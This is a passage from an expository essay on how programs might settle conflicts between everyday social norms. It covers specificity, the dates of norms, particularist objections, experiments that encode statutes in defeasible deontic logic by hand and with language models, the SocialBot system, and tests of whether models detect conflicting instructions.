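A more basic problem, which better data would not solve, is that the number of people who accept a norm is different from how much the norm matters when it applies. Almost everybody agrees that guests shouldn't interrupt a wedding speech, while fewer would agree that you should step in when a stranger is rough with their child. But if a guest starts shaking a toddler during the speech, many people would still want somebody to interrupt. Conflicting norms could also tie, since "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" and "You shouldn't criticise a gift" might well both fall in the top bracket.

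Two other labels in Social Chemistry, legality and cultural pressure, might do slightly better. A program could rank rules that the law supports above the rest, so that "Don't drive after drinking" defeats "Give your friends a lift when they ask." This seems sensible, but most rules of thumb concern choices where either option is legal. Cultural pressure is closer to the strength of a norm, but people can feel strong pressure over trivial things, such as what to wear to a wedding.

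Researchers who need a priority between everyday norms may write one themselves. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) use norms such as "In a serving task, you should serve with kitchen items that are clean". For conflicts, they add norms that state a ranking, for example that someone who is tidying should deal with hazards before dirty items. They tested the norms on people, who read about somebody asking a robot for an object and chose which object the speaker meant.

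Abrams and colleagues kept only the scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. In the three remaining scenes about hazards and dirty items, 37% of the answers picked that object alone and another 44% picked it together with others. In five scenes about tidying a library, the figures were 31% and 40%. Agreement between participants was at chance level for both sets of scenes. There were very few scenes. Results were also no better for some norms that involved no conflict, so ambiguous requests may explain the results as much as the priorities do. Still, the results don't support assuming that people share a priority just because it sounds obvious.

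### The date of a norm

Workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry between November 2019 and May 2020. A program that treated these as the dates of the norms, and let later norms prevail, would rank "Keep your promises" above "Visit friends who are ill" if a worker had written the first a month after the second. It would also rank every norm in NormBank, whose workers took part in 2022, above every rule in Social Chemistry.

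Norms change, and sometimes the change determines which rule to follow. During the last months of the Social Chemistry project, the Covid-19 pandemic made it rude in many places to offer a stranger a handshake. Someone who knew this would have preferred "Keep your distance" to "Shake hands when you meet someone". Knowing when a worker typed each rule would not have helped them choose, since a worker in April 2020 could still have written down the old one. Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly NormBank's norms go out of date.

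Even historians would struggle to supply better dates. A statute comes into force on a particular day, but disapproval of a habit usually spreads gradually, and nobody announces that the old norm has ended. Leibo and colleagues also describe changes on a much smaller scale, such as when two people come to trust each other. A joke about somebody's cooking might be rude in the first month of a friendship and welcome in the second year.

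Dates are more useful when people state or show their norms one after another, which isn't true of a list of rules from thousands of strangers. The calculus by Olson and colleagues relies on this order when it models a sister who gives instructions about cooking. *LoSoNA* (2026), which tests whether language models adapt to the customs of a particular group chat, uses transcripts of 20 to 34 messages in which members demonstrate a custom two or three times. If the members changed their custom halfway through, a program could identify the later one.

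### Scope that nobody wrote down

Specificity depends on the conditions of the two norms, but people who state a rule of thumb usually leave out most of its conditions. The rule about asking a partner to stop doing something is worded to cover every habit that makes you uncomfortable. It would therefore be okay to ask your partner to stop visiting their mother if the visits made you uncomfortable. The worker who wrote the rule was thinking about a boyfriend and his ex, and may not have meant anything so general.

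Suppose somebody else writes "You shouldn't ask your partner to give up a friend." Taken literally, the two rules overlap only partly, since the first also covers smoking in bed and the second also covers friends who merely bore you. Neither is more specific, so *lex specialis* doesn't help. But if a program treats the original situation as a condition, the first rule becomes "It's okay to ask your partner to give up an ex as a friend." The second rule covers every such case, so the first is now more specific and prevails. The result therefore depends on a guess about how widely the worker wanted the first rule to apply.

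A collection can record directly where each norm applies, but a rough record is not enough to tell which of two norms is narrower. LoSoNA pairs 22 norms with 17 types of event, such as the release of exam results or the planning of a party, and keeps the 353 of 374 pairs in which the norm could naturally come up. Almost every norm therefore suits almost every event, so comparing norms by their events would seldom show that one is narrower than another.

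The detailed conditions in NormBank are much better for this purpose, but workers typed about 31% of the condition values themselves instead of choosing them from a menu. If one worker types "bereaved" and another types "in mourning", a program has to identify these as synonyms before it can compare the norms.

Ziems and colleagues also paid the workers a bonus for every condition they added, to encourage detail, and this probably worked. But under *lex specialis*, a superfluous condition makes a norm look narrower and so lets it defeat a more general one. Other people who evaluated a sample found only about 82% of the conditions relevant and free of repetition. Some norms in NormBank would therefore defeat more general ones because of conditions that make no difference.

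The evaluators also judged that only 55% of the situations were correct, meaning that the conditions led to the label the worker had given. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One worker described honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, and somebody unfamiliar with the tradition marked it as unexpected. In such cases the more specific norm is right, but only people who know the custom can confirm it.

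### What the gift rules needed

An encoder has to add a lot even in a small case like the three rules about the ugly jumper. The earlier formal version of these rules, with separate atoms for "It's ugly" and "It doesn't fit", depended on the following decisions.

| What the program needs | What the rules contain | What the encoder added |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic labels | "should", "shouldn't", "it's fine" | An obligation, a prohibition and a permission |
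| The person who asks | "a friend" in A, "the giver" in C | The friend is the giver |
| The question | A request for an opinion in A, only "asks" in C | The same atom for both questions |
| The audience for criticism | Nothing | The giver hears it |
| The connection between A and B | Nothing | Calling a gift ugly is criticism |
| The connection between B and C | Nothing | Saying that a gift doesn't fit is criticism |
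| The extent of candour | "the truth" | An opinion of the looks, but not of the size |

Other encoders could reasonably make different choices. C, "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks", may apply only when the giver asks whether the gift fits. The friend in the example asked what the recipient thinks of the jumper. On this reading, C doesn't apply, and nothing permits the recipient to mention the size. The encoder ruled out this reading without comment by using the atom "asks" in both rules.

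Taken literally, "You shouldn't criticise a gift" also forbids the recipient from complaining about the jumper to their sister a week later. Most people would probably limit the rule to remarks that could reach the giver. Encoding that limit adds a condition to B, and B is then no longer more general than C unless C has the same condition.

With the choices in the table, specificity settles the conflict between B and C because the permission is the narrower norm. A program can rank the permission higher without help, so it can conclude that the recipient may say the jumper is too small.

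Specificity does not settle the conflict between A and B, and nothing else in the rules ranks them. The program can work out the ranking that hardly anyone would dispute, but not whether the recipient should tell their friend that the jumper is ugly.

### When a reason changes sides

Some philosophers doubt that even a patient encoder could fill in all the missing conditions. Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles, and their best-known argument rests on holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and in another setting it may be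 a reason to keep quiet.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Danish jurist Alf Ross) thought in 1930 that certain duties, such as gratitude, always count for something, even when a more important duty prevails. Priority orderings fit this view well, because the losing norm keeps its force and could prevail over a weaker one. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, rejects this view and thinks a consideration can lose its force completely or start to count on the other side.

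A friend's question is usually a reason to be candid. But suppose, in the jumper example, that the friend has just lost their job, spent several months knitting the jumper, and asks in a shaky voice, in front of everyone, "Do you like it?" They are asking for reassurance. The question now seems to be a reason *against* saying that the jumper is ugly, since silence might have passed unnoticed if nobody had asked. Ranking B above A would give the right answer for the wrong reason, because the question would still count as a reason for candour, only one outweighed by tact.

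Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, replies that default logic can represent holism without giving up general rules. The reply relies on exclusion, in which one default takes another out of consideration. Applied to the jumper, it needs three defaults:

1. If a friend asks for your opinion, be candid.
2. If the friend is asking for reassurance, disregard default 1.
3. If a friend asks for your opinion and wants reassurance, don't be candid.

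In the ordinary case only the first default applies, and the question supports candour. When the friend wants reassurance, the second default excludes the first, so the question no longer supports candour at all, not even as an outweighed reason. Through the third default, it helps to support the opposite. The same fact can therefore count for or against candour even though the three defaults are general and apply to any friend and any gift, so holism doesn't show that morality has no general rules. Other defenders of principles similarly argue that the ways reasons gain and lose their force may themselves follow rules.

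Particularists have two answers. The first is that the third default misidentifies the reason, because its condition combines the question with the wish for reassurance. Dancy would say that the question alone is the reason, and that the wish is a background condition that makes it a reason. If every relevant circumstance becomes part of the reason, the same reason will hardly ever occur twice. This dispute matters to philosophers, but a program reaches the same conclusion either way. The second answer is that any principles that fit all the cases would be, in Dancy's phrase, "cosmic accidents", true by luck and not because they explain anything. Accidental principles would still be enough for somebody who only wants to know what to say about a jumper, provided someone could find them.

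### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Horty's reply shows that a logic can represent a reason that supports opposite conclusions in different situations once somebody has written the second and third defaults, but those defaults are hard to find. Social Chemistry contains nothing like the second, because its labels don't connect one rule with another. NormBank covers some exceptions through its conditions, but Ziems and colleagues call it "intractable" to list every possible one.

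Philosophers have tried to describe exceptions without listing them. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a silent clause, "and that's it". On this view, an act is wrong if it is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that such generalisations hold in privileged or normal conditions. Both proposals describe quite well how people use rules of thumb, but neither gives a program a way to determine whether the clause or condition is satisfied when, for example, a friend asks in a shaky voice about a jumper.

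A program needs some default for facts it hasn't been given, and defeasible deontic logic treats them as false. This amounts to assuming that every description of a case is complete. If nobody has entered the atom "wants reassurance", or nobody has written a rule that uses it, the program can't apply the exception. It will apply the duty of candour, and if someone has ranked candour above tact, the friend will hear that the jumper is ugly.

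You also can't tell from a rule's wording how many exceptions to expect. "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" could have few exceptions or many. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles with generic statements such as "Mosquitos have wings" and "Mosquitos carry West Nile virus". People accept both, although nearly all mosquitos have wings and only a small share carry the virus. Similarly, *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Vayrynen 2004) concludes that calling a reason a default, meaning that it holds in normal circumstances, doesn't settle how often it holds, because that depends on what the world happens to be like.

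Richmond Thomason, in a review of Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, saw a basic obstacle to learning exceptions from examples. Legislators can draft defaults, but individuals have to learn them, and it is unclear how a learner could tell an exception from evidence against the rule. Suppose a program reads five hundred stories in which people criticise a gift and nobody minds. These might all be exceptions, for close siblings or for joke presents, or the community might have no norm against criticising gifts. Thomason doubted that anyone had a good way to tell. The agent on the bridge in Dargasz's experiments avoids the question only because it accepts whatever rule the judge gives it.

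Some defenders of principles are more hopeful. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people couldn't judge new cases as well as they do unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. If so, the list of exceptions is long but finite, and a large enough collection would cover most of daily life. Their critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that even wise people may fail when a case is entirely new. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, someone still has to discover how the considerations affect one another.

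Language models can speed this up. Ziems and colleagues asked models to supply the conditions for a given norm label, and evaluators judged 61% of the situations from a version of GPT-3 correct, compared with 55% of those the human workers wrote. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would very likely suggest that a friend who asks in a shaky voice wants reassurance. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept this as an exception to candour. If they do, the new rule has all the conditions of the old one plus one more, so a program can give it priority without anyone having to rank the two.

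## Can free text be turned into formal norms reliably?

After deciding which conditions and exceptions a norm has, a person still has to write it as a formal rule by choosing the atoms, separating the conditions from the conclusion and adding a deontic label. If two people do this differently, a program may reach different conclusions from the same sentence, however good its method of settling conflicts.

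Statutes should be the easiest texts to encode, because their drafters choose words carefully, define important terms and state many exceptions. If trained people can't encode a statute consistently, they are unlikely to do better with rules of thumb.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley had three legally trained research assistants encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic (DDL). In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the most important atoms. They then worked alone again on three sections about what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it.

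The researchers measured the similarity between two coders by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average of their two totals. If one coder used 40 atoms, the other used 60 and they shared 10, the similarity was 10/50, or 20%. The average similarity for atoms was 4.27% in the first week and 57.64% in the second. For whole rules, it rose from 0% to 1.01%. So even after the coders had agreed on much of their vocabulary, they wrote almost no identical rules.

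Some of the differences were trivial, such as verb tense or capitalization. When the researchers removed these, the similarity of the rules rose to 16.85% for the first week and 38.72% for the second. Other differences affected only the form of a rule. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two without changing the conclusions.

But some differences could change the result. One coder used a single atom for "research or study", while another used one for each. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so the single atom may be too coarse. Another provision lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use of a work is fair. "Shall" creates a duty here, but one of the three coders left it out.

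The coders also differed over whether to use a ranking when encoding the same text. One section gives the owner of a literary work, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over certain rentals. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of a single rule. Another wrote a general rule and an exception for computer programs, and ranked the exception higher. Both versions are valid, and they agree whenever somebody has recorded whether the work is a computer program. If nobody has, the owner gets the right only under the second version, because the first requires proof that the work isn't a program.

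### With and without supervision

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. The researchers first taught the students DDL and how to build atoms from a sentence's grammar. For example, the subject, predicate and object of "copyright subsists in the work" give the atom "Copyright_Subsist_Work". The groups then encoded some sections while the researchers monitored them, and encoded other sections independently.

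The table compares the two experiments. The last two columns give the similarity after the researchers tidied the encodings or matched them by meaning.

| Coders | Help | Same atoms | Same rules | Atoms after matching | Rules after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three individuals, week 1 | None | 4.27% | 0% | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Three individuals, week 2 | Agreed atoms | 57.64% | 1.01% | 84.86% | 38.72% |
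| Two groups, monitored | Training and monitoring | 88.9% | 86.7% | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Two groups, independent | Training only | 46.83% | 18.05% | 58.22% | 37.5% |

The monitored groups agreed very closely, but the researchers may have steered both towards the same answers. The last row is a better guide to what trained people do by themselves. Even when rules were matched by meaning, the two groups shared fewer than four in ten.

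Neither experiment can show how much the help mattered. In both, the coders had help with sections 31, 32 and 36 but worked alone on the exceptions to copyright in sections 40 to 42, which may be harder to encode. The samples were also very small, and the students in Dhaka were not native speakers of English. Similarity also doesn't measure accuracy, since two groups that make the same mistake count as agreeing.

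### Two hours a page

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, measured how long encoding takes. They taught DDL to a group of lawyers and others, and chose fourteen people who had done well on a trial text. Each then encoded seven passages of Italian law. Encoding took about four seconds per character on average, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. Rates ranged from 1.8 to 5.91 seconds per character.

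To check the results, coders also translated short stories into facts, and a program applied the encoded law to them. The program's conclusions were wrong in about 6% of cases. This test was easier than the copyright experiments in several ways, which may explain why its result looks much better. The coders had already passed a trial and corrected one another's work. Whoever encoded a story could look at the encoded law and use the same atoms. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors if different people encode the law and the stories.

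At four seconds per character, encoding "You shouldn't criticise a gift" would take two minutes. If all 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 were that short, encoding them would take more than 9,700 hours, or over five years of full-time work. The real figure would probably be higher, because rules of thumb leave more of their conditions unstated than statutes do, and the encoder would have to work them out.

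### What language models got right

Language models could remove most of this labour. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 22 short passages from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code about how a phone company must handle complaints. They prompted the models to define the atoms, find the "if … then" structure, identify the deontic labels and write the rules, and included three worked examples in the prompt.

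Horner and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In their own scheme, they first asked whether the rules covered everything in the passage. They then checked five things about each rule:

1. its syntax;
2. its meaning;
3. its deontic label;
4. its conditions;
5. its atom names, including whether the model had reused atoms where appropriate.

A rule that failed one check also failed all the later ones. If the rules didn't cover the whole passage, the score was halved.

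For example, in one passage, a company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. One model wrote four permissions to close a complaint but omitted the general ban on closing it. That omission would limit the passage's score to 0.5 even if all four rules were perfect. If one rule had a wrong condition, it would pass three of the five checks and score 0.6, lowering the average for the four rules to 0.9 and the passage's score to 0.45.

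The other method compared the models' rules with an expert encoding of 52 rules. A rule counted as a full match if its conditions and conclusion both meant the same as in the expert version. Precision is the share of the model's rules that matched, and recall is the share of the expert's rules that the model found.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best precision, 80.56%, when it received all the passages at once, but it wrote only 36 rules and found 29 of the expert's 52. Three set-ups tied for the best recall, 69.23%, or 36 of the 52. One of them was a version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages from the same code. It wrote 45 rules, so its precision was also close to the best, at 80%, but it missed 16 of the expert's rules.

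The models rarely got deontic labels wrong. With an early version of the prompt, a model turned a permission into an obligation, but every label was correct in the comparison with the expert encoding. This is encouraging for rules of thumb, where words such as "should", "shouldn't" and "it's fine" usually make the label clear.

Atoms were much harder to extract. In one test, one model extracted the atoms and another wrote the rules. The results were similar whichever model wrote the rules, so Horner and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from the atoms.

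Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a language model drafted rules for the article of the EU's data protection regulation on when processing personal data is lawful. The model recovered much of the structure, but it also changed the scope of important terms by simplifying or adding things. The study concludes that experts must check the results. Nguyen and colleagues used several cooperating models to encode parts of the same regulation, and likewise traced most failures to the choice of abstractions and fewer to logic.

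### Rules that never meet

The choice of atoms matters especially for conflicts, because two DDL rules that use different atoms for the same act never meet.

The models in the telecommunications study often produced such rules. The expert used one atom, "resolvable15Days", wherever the code mentioned solving a problem within 15 days. The models wrote "resolveIn15Days" for one passage, "resolvedBy15Days" for another and "cannotResolveIn15Days" for a third. Suppose the code required companies to resolve complaints within 15 days but allowed them to take longer after a storm. A model might encode this as follows:

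- complaint ⇒O resolveIn15Days
- complaint, storm ⇒P ¬resolvedBy15Days

After a storm, the program would derive both the duty to resolve the complaint in time and the permission not to. It would report no conflict, and ranking the second rule above the first would change nothing. Someone would have to read the conclusions to notice that the exception had failed.

Inconsistent atoms can also stop a rule from applying. The permission to close a complaint depended partly on whether the company had complied with other clauses. The models created an atom for this but didn't use it when they encoded those clauses. As a result, no rule could establish that the company had complied, and that part of the permission had no effect.

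Specificity is also harder to determine, because a program can't compare a rule about a "gift" with one about a "present" until someone encodes that gifts are presents.

Horner and colleagues tried to increase the reuse of atoms by showing the models the ones they had already used. The models reused more atoms, but often in places where they didn't belong. Giving the models all the passages at once increased reuse slightly, but they then tended to squeeze several facts into one rule. For DeepSeek-R1, recall of whole rules fell from 59.62% to 44.23%.

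A fixed vocabulary might work better. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a method for traffic rules in which the model must use terms that fit a prepared list of the things and relations found in traffic, and must record any stated exception separately. Drivers deal with a fairly limited set of things, such as lanes, lights and other vehicles, but rules of thumb can be about anything. Even NormBank, which gave workers menus of conditions, needed them to type in many of their own.

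However, reusing an atom is not always right. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, encoded an Australian law on the design and sale of financial products. Two clauses state, in the same words, that a product is on offer to retail clients. The coders gave them different atoms because one clause belongs to a prohibition and the other to a duty to keep records.

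Whether a product is on offer is the same fact in both places, but that choice means a user has to enter it twice. If they enter it only once, either the prohibition or the duty won't apply. In other cases, separate atoms are clearly needed, as they were for "It's ugly" and "It doesn't fit". An encoder has to decide whether two phrases describe the same act or fact, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell.

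### The missing ranking

None of these experiments scored the superiority relation separately. Horner and colleagues left it out because it seldom occurred in their data. The two copyright experiments reported figures for atoms and rules. The coders in the Italian study did write rankings, but the researchers counted wrong conclusions, which any part of an encoding could have caused.

One of the worked examples in Horner and colleagues' prompt shows what can go wrong without a ranking. Some companies must keep personal information about a complaint confidential, except as required to deal with the complaint with the industry ombudsman, or if the customer consents. Slightly simplified, the model answer contains three rules:

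- personal_information ⇒O ¬disclose
- personal_information, ombudsman_request ⇒O disclose
- consent ⇒P disclose

If the customer consents, the third rule blocks the first, so the company has a weak permission to disclose the information, which is enough for most purposes. But if the ombudsman asks for the information and the customer hasn't consented, the first two rules block each other, and the company has no duty either to disclose the information or to keep it secret. If the second rule ranked above the first, the company would have to disclose it. A language model could reproduce the sample answer perfectly without settling how the two rules should be ranked.

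The closest thing to a test of rankings is *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), a study in which law students labelled legal texts without translating them into logic. After more than ten rounds of training, they marked various features in 200 provisions. Three students marked exceptions and the norms those exceptions applied to. Three others marked "hierarchy", meaning phrases that rank one provision against another, such as "without prejudice to Article 17(3)".

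The students' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 on which norm an exception applied to and 0.61 on hierarchy. These figures rose to 0.72 and 0.73 after the students learned where they disagreed and could revise their labels, though they didn't see one another's. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions and 0.80 counts as reliable. So trained readers partly disagreed even about rankings that the text expressed. Such rankings were also rare, as each student had marked only 10 to 18 of them in the 200 provisions after the revision.

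When the text gives no ranking, coders may supply different ones. In one of the Italian stories, Alberto bullies his brother Mario for years, and Mario finally poisons him. Under Italian law, poison and premeditation each raise the penalty to life imprisonment. One coder thought the years of abuse amounted to provocation, which can reduce a sentence, and that it probably balanced the use of poison but didn't outweigh the premeditation. The other coders could have agreed on all the atoms and rules and still weighed these factors differently.

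### Is there a correct answer?

So far, precision and recall have been measured against an expert's encoding, which is assumed to be correct. Horner and colleagues themselves doubt that a true standard exists. Every encoding is an interpretation, and in some countries only a court can say authoritatively what a law means. Courts do so only for provisions involved in the cases brought before them.

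Their own data illustrate the problem. An earlier study reported 36 rules in the expert encoding of these passages, while Horner and colleagues counted 52. One passage requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the waiting time *or* want urgent treatment. The expert encoded only the first group. Some models included both, which follows the text more closely, but their extra rules counted as errors. Models also lost marks for using six detailed rules where the expert had used three.

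The ombudsman example also involves interpretation. The code says that information must stay confidential "except as required" to manage a complaint with the ombudsman. The sample answer turns this exception into a duty to disclose the information on request. Another encoder might read it as only lifting the ban and write a permission. Both readings are defensible, and they lead to different results if the company refuses to disclose the information.

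Even a short provision can have many readings. Burdon and colleagues mention a two-sentence provision with 48 readings, because its grammar doesn't show which words belong together. "Phone or visit your aunt if she's ill" is similarly ambiguous, since the condition may apply to both acts or only to the visit.

The law on financial products was harder still. A seller had to describe the intended buyers so that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the product would "likely" suit them. The coders could turn these words into atoms, but the result did little to help a business decide what to do. The coders then consulted the regulator's guidance, which was more concrete but had no legal force. A compliance software company settled the remaining ambiguities.

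Still, some encodings are better than others. One model added a rule that a complaint may be closed because the company has told the customer there is no solution. Nothing in the passage supports that rule, so it is a mistake. *Law And Order* (2026), on tax law, points out that a program can also run without errors and still contain the wrong rule. A fair test should separate mistakes like these from disagreements between reasonable readers.

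### Comparing the verdicts

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) offer a way to find such disagreements without first choosing a correct answer. They asked nine leading language models to formalize ten provisions of EU law, each as a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Each tree answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain use of AI is prohibited.

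The method first uses a language model to identify which conditions in two trees mean the same thing. A program then searches for every combination of those conditions on which the trees give different answers. Finally, a language model turns some of these combinations into short stories for a lawyer to examine.

It is easy to see how this would work for the gift rules. Suppose two encoders translate "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks". For the first, the remark is permitted if:

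gift and asks

For the second, it is permitted if:

gift and asks and asks_about_fit

The two versions differ only when the first two conditions hold and the third doesn't. This happens in the ugly jumper case, where a friend who has given someone a jumper asks what they think of it without mentioning the size.

The example also shows why comparing the rules themselves isn't enough, since the two versions look almost the same but give different answers in an ordinary situation. Vernie and Grabmair found the same with the EU provisions, where formalizations with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases. In one of them, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this point.

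These models were much newer than those in the telecommunications study, so better models will not remove every disagreement. Where the text has two readings, a model that always gave the same one would only hide the ambiguity. The method also depends on a language model to match the conditions, and Vernie and Grabmair could check whether the matches were consistent but not whether they were correct.

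For rules of thumb, comparing the verdicts of two encodings seems more promising than comparing their atoms. People who have never seen a formal rule can still say whether a remark about a jumper would be acceptable. If the encodings give different verdicts, one could ask the person who stated the norm which one they meant. That works for a parent or a flatmate, but not for a worker who typed a rule into a form years ago, and no court will rule on what the worker meant.

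The problem of atoms is also much larger for a collection of rules of thumb. The three copyright coders needed two hours to agree on the main atoms for three sections of one statute. Nobody could hold such a meeting for hundreds of thousands of norms by different writers. Horner and colleagues suggest that a program could group similar atoms and let a language model decide which to merge. With the gift rules, the model would have to merge "say that it doesn't fit" with "criticise" for the program to find a conflict between the permission and the ban that a priority ordering could settle.

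## Can machines settle conflicts between norms stated in ordinary language?

Two kinds of program already take norms in ordinary English and act on them. One translates each sentence into a formal rule and resolves conflicts by logic. Its designers can prove how it will resolve a conflict, and it avoids most of the trouble with inconsistent atoms by accepting only a narrow range of sentences. The other is a language model, which works from the text of the norms without formal rules. It can read almost any sentence, but nobody can prove much about how it will respond.

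### Karli's medical records

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a logic-based program that people talk to in Microsoft Teams. In the paper's opening example, a woman called Karli says "Do not share my medical records." After her wedding she adds "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", and once she has children, "You must share my health conditions with my children."

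A parser turns each sentence into a "norm frame", which records a context (Karli has a husband), a behaviour (SocialBot tells him about her prescriptions), a status (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a time stamp. The terms come from an existing ontology, which has to supply facts such as "juice is a drink".

SocialBot treats norms as limits on what it may do, never as reasons to act. If Karli says it must share her health conditions with her children, it is free to answer if they ask, but it doesn't seek them out. Obligations therefore count as permissions, and every norm is either a permission or a prohibition. Because the program handles personal information, it treats sharing as forbidden until somebody permits it. For harmless acts such as walking, Olson and colleagues define a version that treats an act as permitted until somebody forbids it.

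A permission holds unless one of these exceptions applies:

1. The speaker *later* stated a prohibition that is in force in the same situation and covers every act the permission covers.
2. The speaker stated a prohibition, earlier or later, that is in force and covers the act in question, but doesn't cover every act the permission covers.

The table shows which norm prevails where both apply.

| Acts covered | Prohibition stated last | Permission stated last |
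|---|---|---|
| Both cover the same acts | Prohibition | Permission |
| The prohibition covers more | Prohibition | Permission |
| The permission covers more | Prohibition | Prohibition |
| Each covers acts the other doesn't | Prohibition | Prohibition |

So a permission prevails only if it came last and is no broader than the prohibition. Karli's permission about prescriptions meets both conditions. If she then repeated "Do not share my medical records", her husband would lose his access. Olson and colleagues prove these results. They also prove that SocialBot never concludes that an act is both permissible and impermissible.

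The group's 2024 calculus also let later statements override earlier ones, but the new rules add variables, so a norm can refer to "my husband" without naming him, and an assumption about acts that nobody has mentioned. They also allow stronger conclusions from permissions. If Karli permits SocialBot to share her medical records, it may share any of them. That didn't follow in the 2024 calculus, where a permission meant only that the act occurs in at least one acceptable possible world, and SocialBot might share only her blood type in that world. The new reading is closer to what people usually mean by "You may", but the new rules are unsound under the older one.

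One weakness of the program's definitions is that they compare the scope of the acts but not the scope of the contexts. Suppose Karli says "Don't share my medical records while I'm in hospital" and later "You may share my medical records." Both norms concern the same act, so the later permission prevails even while she is in hospital. A lawyer would probably keep the hospital rule as an exception. The result again depends on how a sentence is divided into parts, because SocialBot would also keep the hospital rule if the parser had made the hospital part of the act. The prohibition would then be narrower than the permission.

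### 1,536 dialogues

To test SocialBot, Olson and colleagues constructed 1,536 short dialogues. In each, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user then asks what the first user likes. The researchers wrote the correct reply to each question by hand, and SocialBot gave that reply every time.

They compare this score with guessing among five possible replies, which is a weak baseline. The same people also designed the update rule and decided which replies were correct. The perfect score therefore shows that SocialBot parses these sentences and applies the rule as its designers intended, but not whether other people would resolve the conflicts in the same way.

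In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the correct reply is "I can't say." The prohibition also covers soda and the permission also covers people other than Socrates, so each covers acts the other doesn't, and the prohibition prevails. But someone who heard the two sentences together could easily take the second to mean that Plato's preferences about juice may be shared even with Socrates.

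SocialBot can process only three types of sentence: what a user likes or dislikes, norms about sharing that information, and questions about preferences or campus events. The preferences concern food, drink and academic topics. Olson and colleagues call this "constrained natural language". It excludes most of the ways people state norms, including hints ("Socrates doesn't need to hear about the soda"), vague limits ("unless it's serious") and norms about acts the program has no term for. It also excludes "You shouldn't criticise a gift". The program follows one person's norms at a time and can't weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's, whereas most rules of thumb belong to no one in particular.

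If SocialBot were extended to cover presents, "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" would count as a permission, and "You shouldn't criticise a gift" as a prohibition. Each covers acts the other doesn't, so the prohibition would prevail whichever order the norms came in, and someone given an ugly jumper could not say it was ugly, even if the giver asked. This result would come from SocialBot's rule of favouring prohibitions, not from anyone ranking tact above candour. That rule makes sense for privacy, where a leak is usually worse than an unanswered question.

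Changing the wording could also reverse the result. Suppose the two rules were, in order, "You should keep quiet about a gift's faults" and "Don't hide your opinion from a friend who asks." The honesty rule would now be the prohibition, and it would prevail. Bobbio's objection to ranking legal rules by their form also applies here.

### Giving the text to a language model

Language models can easily handle hints and vague limits, but they have to detect a conflict before they can handle it well. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The researchers wrote 100 tasks, such as writing an email or a review, and used GPT-4o to add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then added constraints that contradicted the existing ones, and students checked and corrected them. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences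 and also at least ten.

The first experiment tested whether models could detect a conflict in an instruction. He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts it found. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 67.1%, showed little sign of distinguishing instructions that contained conflicts from those that didn't. The five smallest models scored even lower.

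Conflicts between constraints of different kinds were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind, such as two lengths, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase that didn't fit a required style. Conflicts between candour and tact are more like the harder cases, because the two rules cover different subjects.

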